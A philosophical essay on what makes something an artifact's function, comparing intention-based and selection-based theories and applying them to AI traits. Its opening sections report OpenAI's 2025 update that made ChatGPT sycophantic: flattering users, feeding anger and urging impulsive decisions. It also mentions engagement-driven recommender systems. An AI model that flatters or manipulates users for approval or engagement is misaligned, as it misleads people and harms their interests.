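# Intended and Selected Functions of Artifacts and of AI Model Traits

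## What it means for a thing to have a function

A thing's function is what it is for. A corkscrew is for pulling corks, and a kidney is for clearing waste from the blood. When we say what a thing is for, we pick out one effect from everything it does or could do and treat the others as incidental. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over what makes such a statement true. Most of them started with the organs of living things, and the argument then spread to artifacts, which are things that people make or shape. AI systems are artifacts too, but they are an awkward case because their makers do not write most of their behaviour by hand.

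Flattery by a chatbot shows how awkward it can be to say what a trait's function is. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users more than the facts or their interests warranted. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not intend the change, and its written guidelines for its models discourage such behaviour. But the developers had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which can favour agreeable replies, and the few users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

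Chatbot makers say openly what they want from their models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to be "genuinely helpful". Yet Anthropic still measures sycophancy in Claude, and reported in 2026 that one version showed it half as often as the previous version when people asked for guidance on relationships. If makers want helpfulness and users reward praise, there are several possible accounts of what the flattery is for. It may have no function and be a by-product of training, like the heat of a light bulb. Its function may be to win approval, since approval is what got it into the model. Or its function may be to keep people in the conversation, whatever anyone at the company intended. Nobody can choose among these answers just by reading more of the chatbot's replies, because the people who give them disagree about what a function is.

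### Effects, uses and lucky accidents

Close inspection does not settle the function of simpler artifacts either. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton (2020) imagines an archaeologist from Mars who visits Earth after an explosion has destroyed nearly everything and finds two almost identical objects, far apart. With a good microscope, the archaeologist could rule out trousers, tyres and drinking vessels, but could not tell what the objects are for or whether each is a whole thing or a piece of one.

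Everything has more effects than it has functions. In an example from Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, a laptop fan cools the computer and also hums. The hum is as regular as the cooling and comes from the same spinning blades, but nobody thinks the fan is for humming. The stock example from biology, which appears in Garson's *Function and Teleology*, is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes throbbing sounds. Even a useful effect need not be a function. Some astronomers have suggested that Jupiter shields the Earth by sweeping up meteors in its gravitational field, but *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts* (Bourgeois 2014) observes that none of them has proposed that this is Jupiter's function, except perhaps as a metaphor.

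An artifact's function can differ from what people usually do with it, as paper clips show. Eaton cites a survey in which three clips in every ten went missing and only one in ten ever held papers together. TIME's *The Gem of the Gizmos* seems to tell another version of the same story, in which a Munich manufacturer sent out spies to trace 100,000 clips. One in five had held papers together. Card players had used 19,413 as chips, 15,842 had been used to clean typewriter keys, and people on the telephone had bent 14,163 out of shape. Smaller numbers had held up stockings, reamed out pipes and tightened screws. These figures are unreliable. The share of clips used on paper differs by a factor of two between the versions, and the Munich clips put to other uses or lost add up to exactly 80,000, which leaves a suspiciously round 20,000 for paper. But the point holds for any plausible figure, because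 a clip used only as a poker chip is still a paper clip, and the function of paper clips is still to hold paper.

Common use is neither necessary nor sufficient for a function. Eaton gives the examples of a kitchen fire extinguisher that has never put out a fire and a car bumper that has never touched another car. Most of the pellets from a shotgun hit nothing. Conversely, a fork that someone keeps only for scraping burnt pans is still a fork, which its owner uses *as* a scrubber. People easily distinguish what a thing is for from what it merely serves as, and the distinction does not depend on how often the thing is used in each way.

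An object can also do something useful by luck without that being its function. The philosopher Larry Wright described a steel belt buckle that stops a bullet and saves its wearer's life. That is very likely the most valuable thing the buckle will ever do, but it is not what the buckle is for. An archaeologist who knew only about the rescue and classified the buckle as a bullet stopper would be mistaken. The answer would be less clear if tailors heard of the rescue and began fitting steel buckles because of it. Much of the dispute over artifacts concerns why that should make a difference.

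### What a theory of function has to account for

Philosophers who disagree on most other points tend to accept the same three requirements for a theory of function. Artiga lists all three, and Eaton and Garson use much the same ones.

The most basic requirement for a definition of function is that it distinguish functions from side effects correctly. It should count cooling as a function, but not humming or Jupiter's pull on meteors. People also use function to decide what the parts of a thing are. A bicycle's tyres and chain can be removed from the frame, and so can its basket and horn, but Eaton counts only the tyres and chain as proper parts, because a bicycle needs them to do what it is for.

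A function also sets a standard. The fan malfunctions if it stops cooling but not if it stops humming. It regularly did both, so the standard cannot be a record of past behaviour. Philosophers call this feature normativity. Eaton borrows a definition from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, for whom a norm can be "any kind of measure from which actual departures are possible". The standard need not be moral, so a thumbscrew can be an excellent thumbscrew even though it is an instrument of torture. Bourgeois illustrates normativity with a car engine. Under a purely physical description, two pieces of metal slide and push against each other, and it makes little sense to ask whether they do it well. If we call one of them a valve, a mechanic can ask whether it closes properly.

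Malfunction is hard to account for because a broken thing has to keep the function that it cannot perform. A spoon with a hole in it is defective because it is still meant for carrying soup, whereas a pebble, which carries soup no better, is not defective. The philosopher Christopher Boorse rejected this requirement and held that a broken artifact has no function until someone repairs it. Eaton asks what "repair" could then mean, if not returning the thing to a state in which it can do what it is for. Boorse might answer that repair only restores what the thing used to do, but that doesn't cover items that left the factory broken and never worked, which are common enough, so Eaton's reply looks sound.

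Whether the chatbot malfunctions when it praises a bad business plan depends on which function we judge it by. The praise is a malfunction if the chatbot's replies are for giving honest help. But if its tendency to flatter is for winning approval, that tendency is working as it should when the praise wins approval, and people who complain are objecting to the function rather than to a fault.

The remaining requirement is that a thing's function help explain why it is there and why it has the form it has, or in a phrase Eaton takes from the art historian Michael Baxandall, "Why at all and why thus?" Windscreen wipers are on cars because they clear water. A laptop contains a fan, with blades of a certain shape, because fans cool. These explanations seem to run backwards, because the cooling happens after someone has installed the fan, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one. The designer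 David Pye concluded that talk of functions, understood as activities proper to things, "will not square with physics". Garson sees two ways to keep such talk. One is to find a respectable causal route by which an effect can help explain the presence of the thing that produces it. The other is to argue that statements of function were never causal explanations.

It is hard to meet all of these demands at once. Philosophers have tried to meet them by appealing to the intentions of makers and users, to histories of copying, and to the part a thing plays in a larger system. Eaton adds that a good account must also allow functions to change over time.

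### Kinds and single items

"The function of a paper clip" can refer to paper clips in general or to one particular clip. Eaton holds that statements of function are primarily about kinds, and that a single item has its function because of the kind it belongs to. This resolves several of the cases above. The extinguisher that has never been used on a fire is still for putting out fires because that is what extinguishers are for, and the fan that arrived broken counts as defective because it can't do what fans are for.

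The view that functions belong first to kinds also helps with a case that Garson raises. Suppose a doctor hears something wrong in a patient's heartbeat and treats the problem in time. The sound then helps explain why that heart is still beating. But on this view the sound doesn't count as a function, because it doesn't explain why there are hearts.

As Eaton concedes, appealing to kinds leaves the problem unsolved. Something must still give the kind its function, and it can't be whatever members of the kind usually do, or paper clips would have the function of getting lost. New inventions raise another difficulty. When Gideon Sundback made the first zipper, it belonged to no established kind, yet, as Artiga argues, it already had the function of joining two edges of cloth. A theory that explains functions only through kinds with a past therefore needs a separate explanation for the first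 member of each kind.

With AI, we must also ask what counts as the kind. One gushing reply is a single event, like one clip in one card game. The tendency behind it is a better candidate for having a function. It appears in many replies and can be stronger in one version of a model than in the next. A stable tendency of this sort is a trait of the model, and understanding how a model gets its traits requires knowing roughly how developers make it.

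### How developers make chatbots and recommender systems

The component of ChatGPT that writes the replies is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these models as layers of simple processing units, in which the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During pretraining, developers run vast quantities of text through the model, and an algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusts each weight to reduce the errors in the model's predictions.

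A language model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produces George W. Bush, then continues off-topic with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower material. They usually start with examples of good answers, then use human ratings. People compare pairs of replies, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies people prefer. They then adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, as Lambert notes, and any quirk in the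 ratings can pass through it into the chatbot. Developers now combine this method with others, such as training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer.

Before a wide release, a company may run an A/B test, in which it gives randomly chosen users different versions of the product and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and patterns of use.

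Companies also run A/B tests on recommender systems, the software that selects which videos, posts or products to show each person. A typical recommender predicts from past behaviour what someone will click on, watch or buy, and ranks the items accordingly. Its developers often judge a new version by engagement, measured by clicks, replies, time spent and return visits.

Users' reactions affect which behaviour a system ends up with at several points in these processes, whether or not anyone has decided that the behaviour is good. Flattery may still be a by-product with no function, like the hum of a fan. The question is whether traits of AI systems such as flattery and the pursuit of engagement can acquire functions that their developers never intended, and whether the evidence shows that any have.

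## Intended functions: what designers and users have in mind

In everyday terms, a corkscrew is for pulling corks because somebody made it to do that. If function depends only on what designers and users intend, then an AI behaviour that no developer wanted and no user exploits has no function, however reliably it keeps people talking. Philosophers have developed the everyday explanation into several theories, and the better ones are hard to refute.

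### The simple intention theory

The simplest form of the theory, which Artiga states in order to criticise it, is that an object x has the function F if and only if some agent designs, makes or uses x in order to F. Artiga attributes it to Karen Neander, John Searle and Lynne Rudder Baker, though they disagree about how an object gets its function. Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, quotes a definition from Neander on which an artifact's function is the end for which an agent designed it, made it, or merely put it in place or kept it. The agent need only hope for the effect. It follows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, that a person who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the heel that function.

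Searle pays particular attention to functions that groups create. Gold ingots and bitcoin have almost nothing physical in common, but both can be money because enough people accept them as money. Baker's view is narrower than Neander's. In a passage that Juvshik quotes in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, Baker holds that the designer's or producer's intentions determine an artifact's proper function, so a shoe used as a hammer is still a shoe.

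Amie Thomasson's theory belongs to the same family but covers artifact kinds, not just functions. On this theory, a thing is a spoon only if its maker intended to make a spoon, largely succeeded, and had an idea of spoons that largely matched that of earlier spoon makers. The idea can include more than function. Sponges and paper towels both wipe up spills, but they are different kinds partly because people normally rinse sponges and throw paper towels away. The inventor of a new kind has no earlier makers to match, and so decides what counts as a member. In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki (2023) compares Thomasson's inventor to a parent, who cannot get the name wrong when naming a child.

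The simple theory accounts for several of the cases that make functions puzzling. Sundback's first zipper had a function because Sundback wanted it to join cloth. A fan that left the factory broken doesn't do what its makers meant it to do. Bamford adds the Sydney Opera House, which certainly has a function, though it isn't a copy of any earlier building and nobody means to copy it.

A maker can intend an object to be almost anything, so intention alone is not enough to give it a function. Juvshik borrows the example of someone who pushes dirt into a little pile and claims to have made a chair. Koslicki imagines a person trying to turn a pen into a thermometer by hanging it near a window, or by announcing that it is one. *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (de Ridder 2006) describes a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. No chair,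 thermometer or spacecraft results. Baker and Thomasson can exclude these cases because both require the maker to succeed to a reasonable degree, but it is hard to say how much success is enough. A strict requirement would imply that an early zipper that jams has no function to fail at, which would remove one of the best cases for the theory.

### Use plans and the ICE theory

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two Dutch philosophers of technology, deal with the mad designer by requiring reasons as well as intentions. They start from the use plan, a series of considered actions, including handling some object, by which someone means to reach a goal. Their example in *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009) is making coffee, where someone puts water in the pot, fills the filter with grounds and carries on until there is a fresh cup. On their account, designing is primarily constructing such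 a plan and communicating it to other people, and secondarily describing a new object to go with it.

Their theory of function goes by the initials ICE, for intention, causal role and evolution. It states when a person may justifiably ascribe to an item x the capacity to do F as its function. The ascription is always relative to a use plan and to some body of evidence, which they call an account. The conditions are these:

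- I: the person believes that x can do F, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because x can do F.
- C: the person can justify both beliefs from the account.
- E: the person has communicated the plan to others and vouched for these beliefs, or else has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

"Evolution" here means only the passing of plans from designers to users and from one user to the next.

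Suppose someone buys a coffee machine. The owner believes that it can heat water and run it through the grounds, and that this is part of the reason why following the steps produces coffee, which meets condition I. The owner may base these beliefs on the manual or on having watched a colleague use the same model, and an engineer at the manufacturer could cite tests on prototypes. Any of these meets condition C. The plan came from the manufacturer through the manual, which meets condition E. The owner can therefore justifiably say that the machine is for brewing coffee. The machine also gurgles and warms the kitchen, but neither effect is a function because no step in the plan depends on it.

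The matchstick spacecraft fails condition C because nobody could justify the belief that it will fly. A fork whose owner privately uses it to scrape pans fails condition E, at least until the owner recommends the practice to somebody. Even then, scraping would not be what Houkes and Vermaas call proper use, which means carrying out a plan with social standing, typically one that recognised designers have made known. They also allow one object to have different functions under different plans. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller for someone who takes an occasional high dose, and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day.

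Malfunction is harder to handle. De Ridder, who largely accepts the theory, imagines that a practical joker has removed the microphone from a phone. All three conditions hold until the owner finds out. The owner then stops believing that the phone can carry a voice, so condition I fails. As a result, the owner loses the right to ascribe the function just when there is reason to call the phone broken. De Ridder therefore amends condition I to require only the belief that the phone has *or should have* the capacity. This gives the right verdict, but a theory of function has to explain that "should". De Ridder's explanation, which comes up again below, depends on the social position of designers.

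### Fire escapes and the design brief

Bamford defends the older and plainer view that a thing's function is its intended use or effect. Bamford's main example is the New York fire escape. In 1860 the city began to require large tenements without a fireproof internal stair to have fireproof outside balconies on each storey, connected by fireproof stairs. Many of the structures were flammable, blocked or incomplete, and anyone climbing down had to pass flats that might be on fire. A 1900 survey of one Brooklyn ward found that most tenements had either no fire escape or only precarious ladders. Tenants found the balconies very useful for storage, drying washing, airing bedding and sleeping outdoors, which made escape even harder.

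Bamford argues that fire escapes remained fire escapes even when people used them for laundry, because they were there to meet building regulations that required a way out. If use determined function, they would have been for laundry. Cluttering them was an offence, though magistrates were reluctant to punish it.

Building codes can also set a standard before any use. Under the Building Code of Australia, a spectator stand for 120 people needs exits with a total clear width of 1.25 metres, and one for 280 people needs 3 metres. The code covers sizes of stand that may never be built. Regulators reach such figures through analysis, simulation and testing as well as from past failures, so they can know what the exits are for before a fire in a full stand.

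Like the paper clips used as poker chips, the fire escapes are evidence against equating function with common use. They are weaker evidence against theories that base function on why people kept making copies, because on Bamford's own account builders reproduced the fire escapes to provide escape. Whether some earlier fire escapes must actually have saved people remains in dispute.

Bamford traces the designer's intention back to the design brief, the set of requirements a thing must meet under the conditions in which people will use it. An artifact's function is to satisfy the requirements that concern what it does. The brief may also include a price and delivery date, but these aren't part of the function, so a building that opens late does not malfunction. The brief may be vague or unspoken, as when shoppers expect a kettle to boil water, but Bamford holds that every rational design presupposes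 one.

Bamford doubts that use plans can serve the same purpose, since a plan for using a building is already part of the architect's response to the brief. Many people affected by an artifact also follow no plan. A theatre audience experiences the lighting, babies wear clothes, and a forbidding prison can deter people who never enter it. People fleeing a fire may be too frightened to carry out a series of considered actions. Houkes and Vermaas could answer that somebody usually carries out a plan on such people's behalf, as the stage manager does with the lights. The prison is harder for them to explain because it can deter passers-by without anyone using it in any ordinary sense, so "intended effect" looks like the better general notion.

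### Whose intention counts

A firm might want an app that keeps people looking at it, while its engineers want one that answers questions quickly and the app's users want company. On the simple theory, the app has all three functions because each party designs, makes or uses it for something, so the theory does not determine which shortfall would be a malfunction. The ICE theory assigns a function relative to each plan and allows the plans to be ranked by their social standing. A purpose that the firm's managers never passed on to anyone would not meet condition E.

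The philosopher Beth Preston, who explains artifacts' functions by their history of use and copying, thinks that intention theorists have no principled way to rank the purposes of designers and users. If a designer's purpose can give an artifact a function, she argues, a user's purpose must be equally able to do so. Bamford answers that designers are obliged to satisfy users' purposes as the design brief expresses them, and have no special privilege.

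The brief for Anderton House, a small family home in Devon, contained a conflict of this kind. The husband wanted to keep working in the living room, and the wife did not want to look at his mess. The architects gave him a low-walled workstation on a level above the living area, where he could see out but his papers were mostly hidden. Both clients doubted it would work, but within three weeks of moving in they called it the best thing about the house.

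Good design can evidently reconcile purposes that look opposed, but in Devon the clients were also the users. A landlord who pays for a fire escape does not expect to use it, and a software firm may want more of its users' time than they want to give. When a brief expresses client purposes that work against the users' interests, Bamford's argument from obligation gives no reason to treat the brief as decisive.

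Intentions can also diverge over time. Koslicki borrows Hilary Kornblith's example of the carabiner, the metal clip that climbers use. If its first maker had meant it as a knuckleduster but everyone since had used it as a connector, the maker could hardly claim that its function is punching people. The telephone may be a real example, if Alexander Graham Bell first intended it as an aid for people with impaired hearing.

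Koslicki considers several replies on behalf of the intention theorist. One describes Bell's intention more broadly, as turning sound into electronic signals, but that misstates what Bell was trying to do. Another gives the telephone both functions, which oddly makes telephones and hearing aids one kind of thing. A third counts the intentions of either makers or users, but doesn't settle what the function is when they conflict. Koslicki takes more seriously Simon Evnine's proposal that users who deliberately establish a new use create a new kind of thing under the old name. Evnine compares this to a community that reclaims a slur and turns it into a different, inoffensive word.

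Another, simpler reply is to count the intentions of later makers too. Bell's successors were as much makers of telephones as he was, and they built them so that people could talk at a distance. Their intentions, together with those of their customers, can determine what telephones are for now.

This reply brings the theory closer to its rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Preston's position is that people intend to make plates only in a culture that already has plates, so the intentions are copied along with the plates. If makers have these intentions because earlier copies served well, the history of copying starts to look like the real explanation. Bamford would answer that past success is never enough, because makers copy what they expect to be useful. A country about to adopt the metric system has no reason to keep making rulers in inches, however well they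 have served.

### Whether an intention can set a standard

Eaton has a more basic objection. A maker's goals may guide the shaping of the material, but it would take "magic or something like it" to deposit those goals in an inanimate object. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the intention must be in the object, but an intention theorist need not think so. Nothing inside a banknote makes it money. On Searle's account, it is money because of its relation to the people who accept it. Eaton's preferred source of standards, the history of what people selected earlier objects of the same kind to do, is not inside the object either.

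It is harder to explain why one person's intention should set a standard for others. De Ridder answers that people can normally rely on designers to be competent, meaning that designers have good grounds for their beliefs about their products, build them with skill and describe them truthfully. Law and commerce penalise those who do not. Other people are therefore entitled to take the designer's word for what a thing ought to do. If a car has started every morning for a year and then fails to start, the owner can say that it ought to have started, and could have said so on the first day if it had failed then. If the sound of the engine has always sent a child to sleep and one evening does not, the owner has a much weaker complaint, even though this effect may have been just as regular, because the engineers took responsibility only for the car starting.

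This gives "should" a meaning in De Ridder's amended condition. It also makes the theory depend less on intentions, because the standard now comes from a public undertaking by people in a recognised role. A lone tinkerer who tells nobody about an invention has the intention but has made no such undertaking.

### Inventions that began as accidents

Eaton also points out that many artifacts did not come about as planned. Teflon resulted from a botched attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to make a malaria treatment. Frank Epperson discovered the ice lolly by leaving a fruit drink with a stick in it outdoors on a freezing night. Charles Goodyear got vulcanised rubber by spilling a mixture on a hot stove, although this is a milder case because he had been trying to make that kind of rubber.

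Eaton observes that in each story somebody noticed that the result did something desirable and chose it for reproduction. The intention theorist can accept this. An accident can produce a substance without giving it a function, and the failed refrigerant had none until somebody saw a use for it. It then acquired a function in the way Neander allows, when an agent keeps a thing for the sake of an effect. These histories refute only the claim that a function must come from the maker's original plan.

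These examples also cannot show whether the decision to use the products or the later copying gave them their function, because people did both for the same reason. A better test would be a feature that people keep reproducing because of an effect none of them has noticed. Sociologists call such effects latent functions, and Artiga counts them among the worst problems for the simple theory.

### Intended purpose in European law

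Lawmakers need a test that officials can apply, and the European Union's AI Act largely uses intention. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, an AI system's intended purpose is the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider is the person or body that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The evidence for the provider's intention is its instructions for use, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. An engineer's private hopes and users' habits do not count. As with condition E of the ICE theory, somebody must have communicated the purpose.

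The Act also uses intended purpose as a standard elsewhere. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose. An unplanned change to a system already on the market can count as a "substantial modification" if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this approach to safety functions. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and according to the preamble, the provider determines that purpose. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose.

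Besides declared purposes, the Act considers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Bamford makes the same allowance for train seats. They are not for putting feet on, but passengers will do it, so a designer should choose the fabric accordingly.

The 2026 amendment goes further for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Providers may not market a system intended to generate such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generates it. A foreseeable effect can thus lead to the same ban as an intended one, though the law does not classify that effect as a purpose.

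General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, fit awkwardly into this scheme. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that the Act's first draft did not cover them. The text now in force defines them by capability. Such a model displays significant generality, can competently perform many distinct tasks however the provider markets it, and can form part of many different systems. The definition of intended purpose applies to AI systems, so an intended purpose arises when a provider builds a system on the model and states what that system is for.

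A chatbot's tendency to flatter is neither an intended use nor a misuse under the Act. Providers do not list flattery among the uses of their products, and a person who is flattered may be using the chatbot as the provider intended.

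## Selected functions: what earlier copies were kept for

People may keep making a thing because of an effect its first designer never thought of. If tailors did start fitting steel buckles because one had stopped a bullet, that effect would partly explain why later belts had them. Selection theories of function start from such explanations and hold that a thing's function is the effect that caused earlier things like it to be copied or kept, whether by people or by natural selection. Philosophers developed most of these theories for organs such as hearts and kidneys and only later applied them to artifacts such as forks.

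### From Wright's formula to Millikan's histories

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. A laptop fan's cooling meets both conditions, but its hum fails the first, because nobody installs a fan for its hum.

The trouble lies in the word "because". Wright refused to read "X is there because it does Z" as shorthand for "X is there because things like it did Z in the past". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Wright then never explains how a fact about what X does now can cause X to be there now. Millikan's own definition relies on the past instead. The full version fills two chapters of an earlier book, but roughly, an item A has F as a proper function only if it meets one of two conditions, and meeting one is close to sufficient:

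- Direct proper function: A originated as a reproduction of earlier items, for instance as a copy or a copy of a copy. Those items actually performed F, partly because they had the properties that A reproduces, and A exists because of those performances.
- Derived proper function: A is the product of an earlier device that had the performance of F as a proper function. In its circumstances, that device normally gets F performed by producing an item like A.

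A kidney's direct proper function is to clear waste from the blood. Earlier kidneys did this, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce, and today's kidneys exist partly for that reason. A diseased kidney has the same function even if it can't clear waste, because the function depends on what earlier kidneys did.

For Millikan, the main advantage of defining functions by history is that it explains malfunction. Resemblance to working items can't do this. A piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being a defective oar, and nobody could list the features that a broken can opener must share with working ones to count as a can opener. A mating display can also have the function of attracting a mate even if most displays fail, as long as enough earlier ones succeeded to explain why later ones exist.

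Suppose that scattered molecules came together by chance and formed an exact double of a living person. Something in the double's chest would pump blood, but under this definition pumping would not be its function, because the double has no ancestors. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. Like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, the definition is meant to describe what functions turn out to be, not what speakers have in mind. Millikan gives the same answer to critics who point out that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection. A definition of this kind must be justified by what it explains, and Millikan agrees that only examples of its usefulness can ultimately defend it.

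### Selection in living things

Karen Neander explained the functions of artifacts by intentions and the functions of organs by natural selection. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, quotes her definition. Under it, the proper function of an item in an organism is whatever items of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused the genotype behind the item to increase proportionally in the gene pool. Inclusive fitness is success in passing on genes, including through relatives.

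Griffiths objects to the word "increase", using a standard model from evolutionary theory. In the model, "Hawks", which fight, enter a population of "Doves", which settle disputes by posturing and retreat from a serious attack. Hawks do well while they are rare, but as they multiply they injure one another more often, and under certain assumptions the population settles at a stable mixture. The proportion of Doves falls throughout this process. Yet avoiding injury explains why any Doves remain, so it should count as a function of their behaviour. Garson adds a real example from ruffs, a species of bird in which about one male in a hundred mimics a female, and selection keeps the type at that low level.

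Griffiths defines proper function by asking only why a trait is present at all. F is a proper function of a trait in systems of a certain type if and only if any selection-based explanation of why some of those systems now have the trait must mention F as part of the trait's contribution to fitness.

Even this definition would give the human appendix whatever function it had in distant ancestors. Peter Godfrey-Smith avoided this by defining a trait's function as the disposition that explains why selection has maintained the trait recently. Griffiths proposes that the recent period be long enough for a useless trait to have shrunk noticeably, as the eyes of cave animals do, given the mutation rate and the size of the population. If a trait has not contributed to fitness by doing F during that period, it is a vestige with respect to F. Artifacts have vestiges too. Classical stone buildings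 repeat details from wooden construction, and Maori carvers make pendants in the shape of fish hooks. These shapes would have disappeared long ago if people had not come to value them as decoration.

### Selection for and selection of

Selection usually preserves far more than the property responsible for it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a child's toy containing balls of several sizes, each size a different colour. Discs with holes divide the toy into levels, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the lowest level. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones, because size and not colour got them through the holes.

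A trait's function depends on which of its effects it was selected for. Ancestral hearts pumped and throbbed, and selection preserved both effects, but only pumping helped animals with hearts reproduce. Throbbing was preserved because it accompanied pumping, just as green accompanied small size in the toy. Colour in the toy is a correlated trait, one that changes under selection only because it is tied to another trait that causally affects what is selected.

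If every small ball is green, a record of which balls fell through the holes to the bottom doesn't show whether size or colour let them through. Someone could find out by painting a small ball red and shaking again, or by looking at the holes. The same holds for any claim about a selected function. A list of surviving versions shows what people or nature kept, but to learn what those versions were kept for, one must know how the selection worked or see what happens when one property changes without the other.

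### From breeders to manufacturers

Eaton extends the theory from organs to plants and animals that people have bred, and then to artifacts. A breeder starts with a varied population, picks individuals with a desired trait and mates only those. In Eaton's view, manufacturers and buyers do much the same with forks. The earliest forks had two widely spaced tines, for holding meat steady during carving and for serving it. Forks with three and then four tines followed, because they were better at carrying food to the mouth. A fork succeeded if people valued what it did, whether or not its maker had planned it.

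The boundary between biological and artifact functions is blurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the anthropologist Dan Sperber: seedless grapes attract people who eat them and then propagate the vine from cuttings. By pleasing people, the grapes still serve the biological function of fruit, which is to spread the plant.

Griffiths also argues for extending the theory because intentions don't account for many features of artifacts. Suppose toolmakers try various shapes over several generations. One shape works better because it is better balanced, so people copy it more often until it becomes the norm, perhaps without anyone noticing the balance. Griffiths argues that the shape still has the function of balancing the tool, since that effect explains why the shape is common, and that even a broken tool of that shape has this function.

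Other artifacts are designed without actual competition between rival tools. Griffiths treats these as cases of hypothetical competition, in which a designer imagines several versions from a limited stock of ideas and chooses one for what it seems able to do. Maori canoe designers, for example, did not have to consider the winged keel because it was not among the designs available to them. An artifact's "fitness" is then its tendency to be reproduced relative to the alternatives, which isn't the same as how well it works.

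Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson give a simpler version in their book *Functional Beauty* (2008), one that doesn't depend on designers' intentions. Under their definition, quoted in Wittingslow's *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty*, an effect F is a proper function of an artifact if and only if artifacts of that kind exist now because their recent forerunners met some need or want in the marketplace by performing F, which led manufacturers to make and distribute more of them.

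Parsons and Carlson also hold that an artifact has only one proper function at a time. On their view, shoes are for walking, so very high heels are poor shoes, however attractive. Wittingslow answers with the history of the high heel at the court of Louis XIV. Heels kept walkers above the filth of the streets, but the king wore them to look taller, and they became a mark of rank. They carried prestige partly because a man who walked unsteadily in them evidently had other people to do his walking for him. Helping people walk and showing rank both led to the manufacture of more heels, so both are functions by Parsons and Carlson's own definition, even though they conflict. Wittingslow seems right, since nothing in the definition limits an artifact to one function, and an artifact that has had several kinds of buyer will often have more than one.

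### How a history settles what was selected

A sharp knife cuts well, cutting well pleases cooks, and pleasing cooks sells knives. Each of these effects helps cause more knives to be made, so a selection theory needs a way to tell which one is the function. Griffiths chooses the intended use, one step before reproduction. Any artifact's ultimate capacity is to get reproduced, but it has this capacity because it can fulfil its intended use, and we name that use when we say what the whole artifact is for. This gives the right result for knives, but it does so by bringing intended use back in to choose the function.

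The choice of link matters most where the people who decide what to copy see only a sign of the good effect. For example, a New York landlord wanted a building's fire escapes to comply with the law, and a balcony that looked like a way out might be enough for that. On the marketplace definition, one could argue that the ancestors of a given fire escape succeeded by satisfying inspectors. A selection theory can conclude that fire escapes are for escaping only if providing a real way out, and not just the look of one, affected which designs builders kept copying. The definition alone can't show whether it did, because that depends on the history of the buildings.

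A related difficulty is that people copy some things that have never had a rival version. Griffiths insists that there is no selection without variation, and a useless trait can last a long time simply because no alternative turns up. Suppose every potter in a valley makes the same jug and nobody has ever tried another. Millikan's direct condition doesn't require rivals, so the jug can have a function if potters make it because earlier jugs held water. Definitions that require selection must be extended to cover such cases. For organisms, Griffiths also counts selection that would have occurred if mutations had appeared at the expected rate. For artifacts, a definition could count selection over alternatives that a designer only imagined.

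Potters also always have the option to stop making jugs. If they would have stopped had the jugs leaked, the jugs' ability to hold water explains why potters still make them. It doesn't explain why the handle is on the left side of the painted pattern if nobody ever tried putting it on the right. A history without variation may therefore be enough to answer Baxandall's "Why at all" but not "why thus" for many details.

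### The first of its kind

The best-known objection to selection theories is that a new invention has no ancestors. Sundback's first zipper was plainly for joining cloth, but it copied no earlier zippers and so had no direct proper function.

Eaton replies that inventions are less new than they look. Thomas Edison gets the credit for the phonograph of 1877, but some twenty years earlier a Frenchman, Léon Scott de Martinville, had a device that recorded sound but could not play it back. Another Frenchman, Charles Cros, had devised a machine to do both a few months before Edison's patent. Edison mainly expected people to use the phonograph for dictation, talking books and the last words of the dying. Its function soon became playing music at home, and manufacturers kept or dropped later changes according to how well they served that purpose. This explains well how phonographs came to be for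 music, but it is a weaker answer to the objection. Scott's device could not play sound back, so its success can't give Edison's first machine the function of playing sound.

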